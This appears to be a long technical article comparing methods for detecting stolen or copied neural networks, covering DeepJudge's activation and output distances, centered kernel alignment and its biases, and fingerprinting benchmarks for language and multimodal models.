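| Input 1, victim model | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Input 1, suspect model | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
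| Input 2, victim model | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Input 2, suspect model | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Neuron A's activations differ by 0.4 on the first input and not at all on the second, so its NOD is 0.20. Neurons B and C have NODs of 0.45 and 0.40. Only neuron C is on in one model and off in the other, and only on the second input, so its NAD is 0.5, while A and B have NADs of 0. For LOD, the gaps on the first input are 0.4, 0.3 and 0, which give a distance of 0.5. On the second input they are 0, 0.6 and 0.8, which give a distance of 1.0. LOD is the average of these two distances, 0.75. LAD is the average of the three NADs, about 0.17.

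NOD and LOD depend on how large a layer's activations are, and LOD also tends to grow with the number of neurons. A threshold that suits one layer of one victim model therefore won't suit another, so the owner has to measure independent models again each time. NAD and LAD always lie between 0 and 1, but LAD is an average of NADs. If both cover the same neurons, they are not separate evidence, and two of DeepJudge's six votes may reflect the same fact.

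### Making an input for each neuron

Many neurons respond weakly to ordinary photographs, or in much the same way from one to the next, so DeepJudge uses a separate input for each neuron to push it beyond its normal range.

The owner first runs all the training examples through the victim model and notes the highest activation that each neuron reaches. That maximum, adjusted by a setting that Chen and colleagues fixed at 3 for images and 1 for speech, becomes the neuron's target. The search then starts from an ordinary, confidently classified example, called a seed. It computes the gradient of the neuron's activation and moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

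x ← x + step size × gradient of φᵢ at x

The search repeats this until the activation exceeds the target. If that hasn't happened after 1,000 steps, the neuron gets no test input.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.5 on the seed, its target is 2.0, and each step raises the activation by 0.1. The activation reaches the target after 15 steps and exceeds it after 16. The finished picture no longer looks like a normal photograph and has no correct label, but it doesn't need one because the tester will compare activations rather than answers.

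Making these inputs for the CIFAR-10 model took about 1,200 seconds with 1,000 seeds, compared with 3.7 seconds for the adversarial examples used in DeepJudge's output distances. Much of the difference comes from the number of steps, since each adversarial example needed only ten. The gap was smaller on ImageNet (1,280 seconds against 228) and largest on a collection of spoken words (4,425 seconds against 1.2). An owner has to make the inputs only once for each victim model, and running a suspect model on them takes almost no time.

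### On-or-off values and early layers

All four distances completely separated the fine-tuned, retrained and pruned copies from the independent models, but some left a wider gap than others. Chen and colleagues conclude that the on-or-off distances, NAD and LAD, work better than the raw ones, NOD and LOD, though their averages only partly support this. The table shows how many times farther from the victim model the independent models were than copies with all layers retrained. These independent models had the same training data as the victim model.

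| Dataset | NOD (raw) | NAD (on or off) | LOD (raw) | LAD (on or off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.5 | 31 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17 | 42 | 15 | 25 |
| ImageNet | 220 | 110 | 140 | 39 |
| Speech Commands (spoken words) | 8.9 | 160 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

The on-or-off version has the wider gap on CIFAR-10, while the raw version has the wider gap on ImageNet, both for single neurons and for whole layers. For ImageNet copies with 60% of their weights pruned, however, NAD has a slightly wider gap than NOD, though LAD's gap is still narrower than LOD's.

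The advantage, where it exists, probably arises because fine-tuning shifts many activations by small amounts. NOD and LOD add up every shift, while NAD and LAD count only those that carry a neuron across the cut-off. Each test input also drives a neuron in the victim model far above its usual range, so the same neuron in a copy can lose some of its response and still be on. In an independent model, there is no particular reason for the neuron at that position to respond to that input. However, NAD and LAD don't register differences that don't cross the cut-off, and they have little noise to remove if fine-tuning hardly moves the activations, as seems to have been the case on ImageNet.

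The choice of layer matters too. Chen and colleagues generated separate sets of inputs for one early and one late layer of the CIFAR-10 model and found that NOD and NAD showed a much wider gap between copies and independently trained models at the early layer. The late layer did worst on copies whose makers had reset the final layer before retraining. This fits the claim that early layers change little, since layers close to a reset one have to adapt to it. Generating inputs for the early layer was also about ten times faster, because the gradient passes back through fewer layers. Two layers of one small network are weak evidence for a general rule, though the explanation is plausible for any classifier that a copier fine-tunes on similar data.

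### What comparison by position assumes

All four distances implicitly require the two models to have matching layers of the same width, with corresponding neurons in the same order. Copies made by fine-tuning or pruning individual weights meet this requirement because they inherit the victim model's layers and neuron order. Chen and colleagues' independent models had the victim model's architecture, so the formulas could at least pair their neurons with the victim's.

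Pairing neurons by position means little, however, because each network starts from random weights. Even if two networks learn the same filter, one may have it in position 5 and the other in position 40. The 64 filters in a late ResNet-20 layer can be arranged in about 10⁸⁹ different orders. Some of the large distance between independent models and the victim model must therefore come from the order of the neurons rather than from what they have learned.

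Two independently trained networks would almost never arrive at the same neuron order by chance, so a close match between neurons is strong evidence that one model descends from the other. A poor match is much weaker evidence of independence, because a copier may have reordered the neurons or trained an extracted copy from a random start. The neurons of a copy trained that way would line up with the victim model's only by chance. Chen and colleagues tested their extracted copies only with the two output distances.

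### Comparing patterns instead of positions

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares layers of neural networks without matching positions. CKA finds which inputs produce similar activations within each model, then compares the two patterns. Guan, Liang and He's sample correlation test does much the same with outputs.

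For the usual linear version, the tester runs the same pictures through both models and subtracts from each activation that neuron's average over all the pictures. For every pair of pictures, the tester then multiplies their activations neuron by neuron and adds up the products. This gives one table of similarities for the victim model, K, and another for the suspect model, L. The score is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ² ),

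with each sum running over all entries of the table. It ranges from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 when the tables are proportional.

Suppose a victim layer has two neurons and processes three pictures, of a cat, a dog and a ship. After subtracting each neuron's average, the activations are (1, 1) for the cat, (1, −1) for the dog and (−2, 0) for the ship. The first neuron separates the animals from the ship, and the second separates the cat from the dog. In table K, the similarity of each picture with itself is 2 for the cat, 2 for the dog and 4 for the ship. The similarity between the cat and the dog is 0, and the ship has a similarity of −2 with each of them. The squares of these similarities add up to 40, counting each pair of different pictures in both orders.

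Suppose the suspect layer has a single neuron, with activations of 1 for the cat, 1 for the dog and −2 for the ship. The squared entries in its table add up to 36, and so do the products of matching entries in the two tables. CKA is 36 / √(40 × 36), or about 0.95. If the neuron instead gave 1 for the cat, −1 for the dog and 0 for the ship, CKA would be only 0.32.

The example shows that the two layers can have different widths. Swapping the victim layer's two neurons wouldn't change the score, because each similarity is a sum over all neurons, whatever their order. But the suspect layer that scored 0.95 doesn't distinguish cats from dogs. CKA gives most weight to the differences that produce the largest activations, so a smaller difference that matters for the task may barely affect the score. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*,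 found this in real networks. They removed the directions in which a layer's activations vary least, and CKA hardly changed even when classifiers trained on those activations became much less accurate.

Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure unaffected by any reversible linear mixing of the neurons can't distinguish between layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs. ResNet-20's early layer has 16,384 neurons, so a tester would need more pictures than that to learn anything from such a measure. CKA avoids this limit because stretching the activations in one direction can change its value, although reordering, rotation and overall scaling don't.

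### Independent models can score high too

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With CKA, the best match was the layer at the same depth 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best of several measures based on canonical correlation, an older technique.

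This result is impressive as a finding about how networks learn, but it is a problem for detecting copies because all ten networks were independent. A copy test needs to measure features that independent networks don't share, and CKA picks up the ones they do. Kornblith and colleagues also found that similarity between independent networks rises with width, and that early layers resemble each other even when one network learned CIFAR-10 and the other CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues' preference for early layers may therefore not carry over to CKA. Early layers change least in a copy, but they are also where independent models look most alike when the comparison ignores neuron position.

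Researchers disagree about how similar independent networks are. Ding and colleagues point out that widely used measures give conflicting answers for networks that differ only in their random start. Experiments comparing trained and untrained networks also conflict. Kornblith and colleagues report that trained networks have much less in common with untrained ones than with each other. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with an untrained one and with one that had memorised random labels. It found fairly high similarity scores in the early layers, although the filters in those layers looked nothing alike.

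### Scores that come from size alone

Standard CKA also gives high scores to unrelated data when a layer has many more neurons than the tester has inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random activations. For two layers with P neurons each and N inputs, it simplifies to

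expected CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1).

With 1,000 pictures, two unrelated layers of 4,096 activations each, the size of ResNet-20's late layer, would score about 0.80. Two the size of its early layer would score 0.94, or 0.99 with only 100 pictures. Real layers should be less affected, because their neurons tend to vary together and behave like a much smaller number of independent ones. But the problem also occurs with real data. When Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with recordings of brain activity, shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures barely lowered the score.

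The first of two main remedies is debiased CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues describe in a later version of their paper. It corrects the estimate so that unrelated data score about zero, and it did so for both random and shuffled data in Murphy and colleagues' tests. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) offer a second correction that works with any similarity measure. They shuffle the inputs for one of the models many times, recompute the score each time, and count only the part of the real score that exceeds what shuffling usually produces.

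Their method also prevents a mistake that a copy tester could easily make, which is to ignore how many pairs of layers were compared. Two ResNet-20 models have 19 hidden layers each, which makes 361 pairs, and the highest of 361 scores will be high partly by luck. Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole search on each shuffled version, so that the chance level includes this luck. *From Plato to Aristotle*, a follow-up from October 2026, shows that correcting the highest score in this way can reverse a trend. With the same activations, the correction alone can determine whether larger models in a family look more similar or less.

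With either remedy, the owner still has to measure independent models to find out how high a score is suspicious, as with every other test. With both, a score of zero means no relationship at all, but independent classifiers trained on the same photographs are related through those photographs and will rightly score above zero.

### Scores that change without the model's behaviour

CKA can also be too low. Davari and colleagues prove that if some of a layer's activations move far enough in one direction, CKA between the original and the altered layer falls to a value that is usually small. In one experiment, they moved the activations of some CIFAR-10 photographs in a direction that kept the classes just as easy to separate. CKA dropped quickly to near zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of just one photograph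 among tens of thousands also lowered CKA, but the shift had to be much larger.

Davari and colleagues then trained a network to raise or lower the CKA between its own layers while keeping its answers the same. Its accuracy started at 85.9% and never fell below 85.4%. The experiment compared layers within one network, not a copy with its victim model, but it weakens the idea that internal similarity is hard to change. The researchers advise using several measures together, especially when nobody knows how a model was made, as is usual with a suspect model.

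Most direct evidence on CKA as a copy test comes from language models. *REEF* (2024) treats a high CKA score between two models' activations on the same texts as a sign that one derives from the other. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) re-tested the method on 34 language models with 200 inputs. REEF ranked the true source first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21, with an AUC of 0.95 or 0.97 depending on the comparison. CKA scores are therefore evidence of ancestry, even with few inputs and thousands of neurons.

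The gap between REEF scores for derived and unrelated models varies widely between victim models. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for two open models. Models derived from Llama-2-7b scored at least 0.93, and two unrelated models scored 0.25 and 0.27. Models derived from Mistral-7B scored between 0.85 and 0.89, but two unrelated models scored 0.75 and 0.83. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore work for Llama-2-7b but would wrongly flag both unrelated models as copies of Mistral-7B.

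## Copies made from stolen weights

A copy made from stolen weights inherits the victim model's decision boundary and hidden layers, so it should be the easiest kind to detect from either outputs or activations. Testing activations requires more access, which is worthwhile here only if it detects copies that output tests miss or gives stronger evidence on copies that both tests detect.

DeepJudge allows a direct comparison, because Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same classifiers in 2021. They trained a victim model on half of the training examples in each of four datasets:

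| Dataset | Victim model | Number of weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet-5 | 108,000 | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 274,000 | 84.8% |
| ImageNet (100 of its 1,000 classes) | VGG-16 | 33.7 million | 74.4% |
| Speech Commands (ten spoken words) | LSTM, a recurrent network | 132,000 | 94.9% |

They then made six copies with each of five procedures: fine-tuning the last layer, fine-tuning all layers, retraining all layers, pruning 20% of the weights, and pruning 60% of the weights. Of their 24 independent models, twelve were trained on the same examples as the victim model and twelve on the other half of the data.

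On CIFAR-10, each of DeepJudge's six distances placed every copy closer to the victim model than any independent model, which gives an AUC of 1. The votes were also correct on the other three datasets, even for copies that had lost much of their accuracy. Resetting the last layer of the ImageNet model and retraining the network cut accuracy from 74.4% to 53.3%, but the output tests and the activation tests both still recognised the copies. Activations couldn't make these verdicts more accurate, so their only possible advantage was a wider margin between copies and independent models.

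### How wide the margin was

The table shows how far each group of CIFAR-10 copies is from the victim model on average, as a percentage of the average distance for independent models trained on the same data. A copy at 0% is indistinguishable from the victim model, and one at 100% is as far away as a typical independent model. RobD and JSD compare outputs, while NOD and NAD compare single neurons. The last row gives DeepJudge's thresholds on the same scale.

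| | RobD | JSD | NOD | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer fine-tuned | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 21% | 27% | 5% | 3% |
| 20% of weights pruned | 17% | 21% | 9% | 3% |
| Last layer reset, all layers retrained | 26% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| 60% of weights pruned | 35% | 39% | 20% | 15% |
| Threshold | 89% | 89% | 58% | 56% |

The activation distances are smaller in every row except the first, where hardly any distance shows a change. Retraining moved the copies about a quarter to a third of the way to an independent model when measured by their outputs, but only 2% to 6% of the way when measured by their neurons. This fits Chen and colleagues' claim that further training changes early layers little. The difference between the two measures was smaller for pruning, because deleting weights throughout the network changes the hidden layers directly.

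These percentages make the advantage look larger than it is in practice, because DeepJudge also sets much lower thresholds for activations. For a copy with 60% of its weights pruned, RobD was 39% of its threshold, NOD was 35%, and the layer output distance, LOD, was 41%, so all three were below their thresholds by similar proportions.

The percentages also don't reflect how much independent models differ from one another. One way to account for this is to divide the gap between two groups' averages by the sum of their standard deviations. For retrained copies and independent models with the same training data, this ratio is about 9 for both RobD and NOD, and about 6 for NAD. With independent models trained on the other half of the data, it is about 8 for RobD, 15 for NOD and 13 for NAD. The ratios don't show a consistent advantage for activations, though the standard deviations are rough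 because each group of independent models has only twelve members.

Among the activation distances, NAD, which compares whether neurons are on or off, had the most consistent advantage over outputs. The others did not give a wider margin on every dataset. On MNIST, retrained copies reached 35% of the threshold for RobD, the output-based distance, but 69% for NOD and 94% for LOD, compared with about 5% for NAD. The average LOD was 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.04 and a threshold of 1.03, so the LOD vote would probably have missed an occasional copy. On Speech Commands, retrained copies reached 61% of the RobD threshold, compared with 19% for NOD and 1% for NAD.

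### When a wider margin changes the verdict

A wider gap between copies and independent models doesn't improve detection if all copies already score well below the threshold and all independent models score above it. The gap in outputs was large enough that a tester might not need many queries. CIFAR-10 copies with 60% of their weights pruned classified about 32% of the adversarial examples correctly, while independent models classified about 92% correctly. Suppose a tester sent ten such examples and called the suspect model a copy if it got six or fewer right. Treating the ten answers as independent draws, the test would miss about 1.5% of these copies and wrongly flag about 0.6% of typical independent models. An activation test could probably not improve much on these error rates.

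A wider margin matters more when a copier changes the model more heavily than the owner expected. Chen and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning data and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The output distances, RobD and JSD, rose markedly as either increased, while the activation distances, NOD and NAD, stayed relatively stable. A copier who keeps fine-tuning should therefore escape an output test before an activation test. However, quadrupling the learning rate also lowered the copy's accuracy by about 20%, so the resulting model may not be worth stealing. Pruning more weights raised all the distances Chen and colleagues examined, including the activation distances, much faster than adding fine-tuning data did.

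The margin also protects an owner who has chosen the test inputs or the threshold badly. DeepJudge normally makes its adversarial examples with projected gradient descent, an attack that changes a photograph in several small steps within a fixed limit. Chen and colleagues also tried the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a mistake. The resulting examples lie so close to the victim model's boundary that even a slight shift in a copy's boundary can undo them. With these examples and the usual rule, RobD missed three of the five groups of copies:

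| Suspect model | Average RobD with Carlini–Wagner examples (threshold 0.897) | Vote for copying |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer fine-tuned | 0.000 | yes |
| 20% of weights pruned | 0.882 | yes |
| All layers fine-tuned | 0.905 | no |
| Last layer reset, all layers retrained | 0.917 | no |
| 60% of weights pruned | 0.940 | no |
| Independent, same training data | 0.999 | no |

The copies were still closer to the victim model than the independent models were. The pruned copies that averaged 0.940 had a standard deviation of 0.013, and the independent models had a standard deviation of 0.002. Ranking the models by distance would have separated the groups well, so the AUC might have remained close to 1 while the verdicts were wrong. With a factor of 0.97 instead of 0.9, the threshold would have been above the average of every group of copies. But an owner can't choose the factor this way without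 sample copies. A wide margin makes the choice less important.

In a later experiment, access to activations changed the result for one copy. *Protecting Deep Learning Model Copyrights with Adversarial Example-Free Reuse Detection* (2024) introduced NFARD, a method that needs no adversarial examples and has one version that uses outputs and another that uses activations. On a benchmark called Reuse Zoo, the output version detected 11 of 12 copies with all layers fine-tuned, and the activation version detected all 12. Both versions detected every copy with retrained layers and every copy with 30% of its weights pruned. Over the whole benchmark, the output version had an F1 score of 0.984 and the activation version had 1.0, the maximum. The F1 score accounts for both missed copies and false accusations.

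IPGuard, ModelDiff and DeepJudge's output test each caught all 12 copies with fine-tuned layers, so the missed copy does not show that outputs were insufficient. In Chen and colleagues' 2021 re-test, however, IPGuard missed copies of this type. Detection probably depends more on how heavily the copier fine-tuned the model than on the name of the procedure.

### Copies moved to a new task

Activations have a clearer advantage when the copier changes the classifier's task. Chen and colleagues made five-class copies from their CIFAR-10 model that read house numbers with 93.3% accuracy, but a tester can't compute RobD or JSD for these copies because their labels don't match the victim model's.

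The hidden layers kept their shape, so the tester could still send the same inputs through both models and compare their neurons:

| Activation distance | Transferred copies | Threshold | Independent models, same training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOD | 0.85 | 1.79 | 3.09 |
| NAD | 1.08 | 6.14 | 10.94 |
| LOD | 2.58 | 6.89 | 11.85 |
| LAD | 0.64 | 3.01 | 5.41 |

All four distances indicated copying, with an AUC of 1. The transferred copies were much farther from the victim model than copies fine-tuned on the original task, but about as far as those with 60% of their weights pruned. Fine-tuning on 40% more house numbers made little further difference. The network evidently learned the new task without major changes to its early layers.

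The independent models in this experiment all classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Chen and colleagues didn't include networks trained from scratch on house numbers, though an owner in a real dispute would need to tell these apart from transferred copies. Such networks would probably be far from the victim model too, since comparing by position gives large distances between almost any two networks with different random starts.

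The result shows a limit of DeepJudge's two output distances, but not of output tests in general. ModelDiff, from Li and colleagues, doesn't need matching labels and recognised every copy adapted to a new task. Sample correlation doesn't need them either, and a test based on mutual information could in principle compare ten-class labels with five-class ones.

The two results are difficult to compare because the transfers were different. Li and colleagues transferred their copies from ImageNet to flowers or dog breeds, which are also photographs of natural objects. The change from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles to house numbers is larger, and a digit classifier's outputs on pictures of animals may preserve less of the victim model's behaviour. An operator could block ModelDiff by returning only labels. An activation test doesn't depend on the final layer's output, but it requires access to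 the hidden layers.

### Comparisons on language models

The largest comparisons of white-box and black-box tests are on language models. A copier can alter such a model by fine-tuning it, pruning it, merging its weights with another model's, or quantizing it (storing the weights less precisely). The results of these comparisons apply only loosely to classifiers, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Many white-box tests for language models read only the weights, not the activations.

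Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Large Language Model Copyright Auditing via Fingerprinting*, built a benchmark called LeaFBench from 149 models in seven families. They compared 13 possible source models with all 149, making 1,937 pairs, and ran eight tests:

| Test | What it uses | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | weights | 0.995 | 99% |
| HuRef | weights | 0.994 | 94% |
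| REEF | activations | 0.896 | 63% |
| Gradient | gradients | 0.798 | 37% |
| TRAP | generated text | 0.712 | 23% |
| MET | generated text | 0.654 | 36% |
| LLMmap | generated text | 0.632 | 25% |
| SEF | generated text | 0.581 | 28% |

White-box tests did better than output tests as a group, but only those that read weights scored nearly perfectly. REEF, the only activation test, had an AUC about 0.10 below theirs and 0.18 above that of the best output test. At a 1% false alarm rate, REEF missed more than a third of the copies. The benchmark's creators suggest that separately trained models have very different weights but may respond to the same inputs with similar activations. This agrees with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that independently trained image classifiers score high on CKA, the similarity measure REEF uses.

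REEF's results also depended on the source model. Its AUC was only 0.75 for Llama-2-7B but 1.0 for Mistral-7B, even though Wang and colleagues had found that unrelated models scored almost as high as Mistral-7B's copies. Across all sources, the AUC was 0.99 for copies altered with small add-on layers called adapters and 0.84 for fully fine-tuned copies. *SELF* (2025) repeated the comparison on 65 models from the same seven families and found a similar order, with an AUC of 0.878 for REEF and 0.987 and 0.986 for two tests that use weights. All three tests missed a model that had been merged with only a small share of the source model's weights.

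Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, report an even wider gap. On 48 altered models, three white-box tests scored 100% and two black-box tests scored 52.1% and 58.3%, but these scores measure different things. The white-box scores are the share of models matched to the correct one of six families, and the 48 cases included no unrelated models that a test could have wrongly accused. The black-box tests check for watermarks, which are secret answers that the owner trains into the model before release, and their scores measure how often those answers survived. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of how well comparing outputs would work for a model without a watermark.

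Xu and Sheng's own test is more relevant to stolen weights. It compares models by the direction in which their activations shift between harmful requests, which they should refuse, and harmless ones. Four versions of Llama-3.1-8B, altered by quantization, adapters, fine-tuning and merging, had pairwise similarities of 0.69 to 0.95. A pruned version's similarity to those four was only about 0.3, but this was still higher than for unrelated models, which generally stayed below 0.1. As with DeepJudge's classifiers, pruning disturbed the activations more than fine-tuning did.

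The reason output tests do worse is less clear. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reading Between the Lines* that a network's non-linear functions compress information about its weights before it reaches the output. They prove that, for a single simplified unit and using an approximation, the gradient of the output contains at least four times as much information about the weight as the output does. Their test, ZeroPrint, estimates the gradient by repeatedly changing a few words in a prompt and recording how the answer changes. It had an AUC of 0.720 on LeaFBench with 200 queries, and 0.778 with more variations of each prompt.

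ZeroPrint was only slightly better than TRAP and much worse than REEF. It estimates the gradient entirely from written answers, so the estimate can't contain more information than those answers do. The theorem supports choosing queries whose answers can be usefully compared, but it doesn't show how well the best possible output test would do.

TOPF, a newer output test, comes much closer to the white-box tests. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) introduced it in November in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*. The tester needs only written answers from the suspect model, and computes how probable each token in them is according to the source model and three unrelated reference models. A small trained network turns these probabilities into a fingerprint, and the suspect model counts as a copy if its fingerprint is close enough to the source model's, relative to the reference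 models'.

TOPF had an AUC of at least 0.946 on five of six source models, and it matched or beat REEF on four. The advantage varied widely:

| Source model | TOPF (outputs), AUC | REEF (activations), AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.946 | 0.986 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.961 | 0.960 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.987 | 0.937 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.822 | 0.954 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.742 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.985 | 0.915 |

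At a 3% false alarm rate, TOPF caught all the copies of Qwen2.5-7B and REEF caught 49%. For Llama-3.1-8B, TOPF caught 54% and REEF caught 90%. The low scores of output tests on LeaFBench were therefore partly due to how those tests used the text. An owner also has some reason to run both kinds of test where possible, because each did poorly on a different model.

### Models that share a public component

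Systems that handle both images and text expose a different weakness in white-box tests. Many combine a vision network with someone else's published language model, then train the parts to work together. Two companies can build separate products from the same public language model without either product being a copy of the other.

Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 154 such models in September. White-box tests designed for language models still did better overall than black-box ones, with AUCs from 0.85 to 0.98 compared with 0.56 to 0.77. But most of the white-box tests gave high similarity scores to models from different developers that had the same or a closely related language component. HuRef, which uses the models' weights, scored Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B at 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical. Both models inherited weights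 from the language model Qwen3-8B, so their high score does not prove theft.

REEF scored the same pair at 0.56 and the four other pairs that Huang and colleagues examined at between 0.29 and 0.54. It separated these models better than HuRef did, although its overall AUC was lower (0.89 compared with 0.98). Training with images presumably changed the activations more than it changed the weights that HuRef measures.

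Huang and colleagues' own white-box test, AttnPrint, measures how strongly each model's text tokens draw on different parts of an image. Its overall AUC was 0.994. It gave four of the five pairs lower similarity scores than REEF did, but its score for Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B was higher, at 0.65. Using internal features that depend on the developer's own training therefore reduces the effect of a shared component but doesn't fully remove it.

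## Copies trained on the original's answers

A copier who has only the victim model's answers must train a new network from random weights, and may choose a different architecture. The new network inherits no layers, so its neurons match the victim model's no better than an independent model's do. DeepJudge's activation distances should therefore be about as large for an extracted copy as for an independent model, if a tester can compute them at all.

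An extracted copy behaves like the victim model because the copier trained it to do so. Output tests can therefore measure some similarity between the two models, while comparing them position by position shows almost none. The amount that output tests find depends on how closely the copy imitates the victim model on the inputs the tester chooses.

Chen and colleagues mention one exception, a type of attack that recovers a network's weights almost exactly from its answers. The resulting model would give practically the same outputs as the victim model, so any output test should detect it. Copies that only approximate the victim model are harder to detect.

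### Three sources of queries

In 2021, Chen and colleagues made extracted copies with three published methods, which differ mainly in where the queries come from:

- Jacobian-based augmentation generates variations on a few real examples. The copier had 150 for MNIST, 500 for Speech Commands and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.
- Knockoff Nets uses a related collection of real data. For CIFAR-10 this was CIFAR-100, for MNIST's digits it was pictures of clothing, and for Speech Commands it was a separate set of recordings.
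- The ES attack uses no real data and builds its queries from random noise.

The table gives average results for DeepJudge's two output distances, RobD and JSD. Their thresholds are beside each dataset's name, in that order. The independent models had the same training data as the victim model.

| Dataset | Suspect model | Accuracy | RobD | JSD | Votes for copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.852, 0.538) | Jacobian-based copy | 83.6% | 0.866 | 0.596 | 0 of 2 |
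| | Knockoff copy | 94.8% | 0.491 | 0.273 | 2 of 2 |
| | ES copy | 88.7% | 0.175 | 0.141 | 2 of 2 |
| | Independent model | 98.4% | 0.968 | 0.614 | 0 of 2 |
| CIFAR-10 (0.816, 0.537) | Jacobian-based copy | 40.3% | 0.497 | 0.541 | 1 of 2 |
| | Knockoff copy | 74.4% | 0.715 | 0.436 | 2 of 2 |
| | ES copy | 67.1% | 0.144 | 0.249 | 2 of 2 |
| | Independent model | 84.2% | 0.920 | 0.603 | 0 of 2 |
| Speech Commands (0.727, 0.405) | Jacobian-based copy | 40.1% | 0.381 | 0.470 | 1 of 2 |
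| | Knockoff copy | 86.6% | 0.618 | 0.303 | 2 of 2 |
| | Independent model | 94.9% | 0.817 | 0.456 | 0 of 2 |

The ES attack failed on Speech Commands, where the new model never exceeded 20% accuracy. DeepJudge detected the Knockoff and ES copies on every dataset where the attack worked, but missed the Jacobian-based copies on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues argue that such poor copies are unlikely to threaten anyone. That is reasonable for models with 40% accuracy, but less so for the MNIST copy, which was 83.6% accurate and received no votes.

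Watermarks did not carry over to the same copies. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to give a secret answer whenever a small logo appeared in the picture. The classifier did so 100% of the time, but its extracted copies did so less than 1% of the time. A copier's queries don't contain the logo, so the answers carry no information about it. An unplanned peculiarity is more likely to carry over if it affects the victim model's answers to ordinary queries.

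### How much of the distance is just inaccuracy

RobD is roughly the suspect model's accuracy on adversarial examples, so a model that is often wrong will have a low RobD even if it is not a copy. The Jacobian-based copy of the speech model correctly classified 40.1% of ordinary recordings and 38.1% of adversarial ones, so the adversarial changes hardly affected it. Its JSD was also about the same as that of independent models. Its single vote for copying probably reflects its inaccuracy, and an equally inaccurate independent model would probably have received the same vote.

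Differences in ordinary accuracy also matter for the better copies. On CIFAR-10, independent models classified 84.2% of ordinary photographs and 92.0% of adversarial ones correctly. Their accuracy was higher on the adversarial ones because DeepJudge starts from photographs that are easy for the victim model. The Knockoff copy's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 71.5%, so the victim model's adversarial examples evidently fooled it sometimes. But that seems to account for only about half of the 20-point gap in RobD between the copy and the independent models. The rest is what one would expect from the copy's lower accuracy on ordinary photographs.

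The ES copy is a much clearer case because it classified 67.1% of ordinary photographs correctly but only 14.4% of the adversarial ones, which its lower accuracy can't explain. JSD is the stronger evidence for the Knockoff copy, though inaccuracy could affect JSD too. Independent models with accuracies of 65% to 75% would have shown whether it does, but Chen and colleagues' independent models were all about as accurate as the victim model.

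### Whether better copies are easier to detect

Chen and colleagues argue that better copies are easier to recognise, so a copier would have to trade accuracy against the risk of detection. Their claim has some support within a single extraction. When they measured the distances repeatedly while extracting the MNIST model, both fell as the Knockoff and ES copies improved, though not for the Jacobian-based copy.

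Of the two successful methods, ES produced less accurate copies than Knockoff, but they were closer to the victim model. On CIFAR-10, the ES copy was seven percentage points less accurate, yet its RobD was about a fifth as large and its JSD was also much smaller. The ES copy was also less accurate and much closer to the victim model on MNIST.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish a copy's accuracy from its fidelity, which is how closely it matches the original. A copy with high fidelity also reproduces the original's mistakes and its answers to strange inputs, neither of which makes it more useful. An output test measures fidelity on a chosen set of inputs, so the claim that better copies are easier to detect is close to true by definition if "better" means higher fidelity. The claim doesn't follow if "better" means more accurate, which is what matters to a copier who wants a working classifier.

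The source of the queries probably explains the difference. The ES copy learned the victim model's answers to artificial pictures, and DeepJudge's adversarial examples are artificial too. The Knockoff copy learned only the victim model's answers to real photographs, which reveal little about how the victim model behaves on other inputs. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the copier's dilemma is weaker than they suggest, because the real photographs produced a copy that was both more accurate and harder to detect.

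### Six tests with 100 queries each

Many services return only a label, which gives a copier less to imitate than Chen and colleagues' copiers had. Godinot and colleagues measured how this affects detection in their 2024 comparison. They combined two existing benchmarks: ModelReuse, which has classifiers of flowers and dog breeds, and SACBench, which uses CIFAR-10. Each test could send 100 queries and was scored by its detection rate at 5% false alarms.

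All six tests caught every unmodified copy and every fine-tuned one. They also caught every quantized copy, except that a test using randomly chosen photographs caught 93%. The other results varied more:

| Test | Transferred to a new task | Pruned | Trained on probabilities | Trained on labels | Trained on labels, adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard (boundary points) | 100% | 94% | 64% | 12% | 2% |
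| ModelDiff (adversarial pairs) | 100% | 94% | 59% | 14% | 16% |
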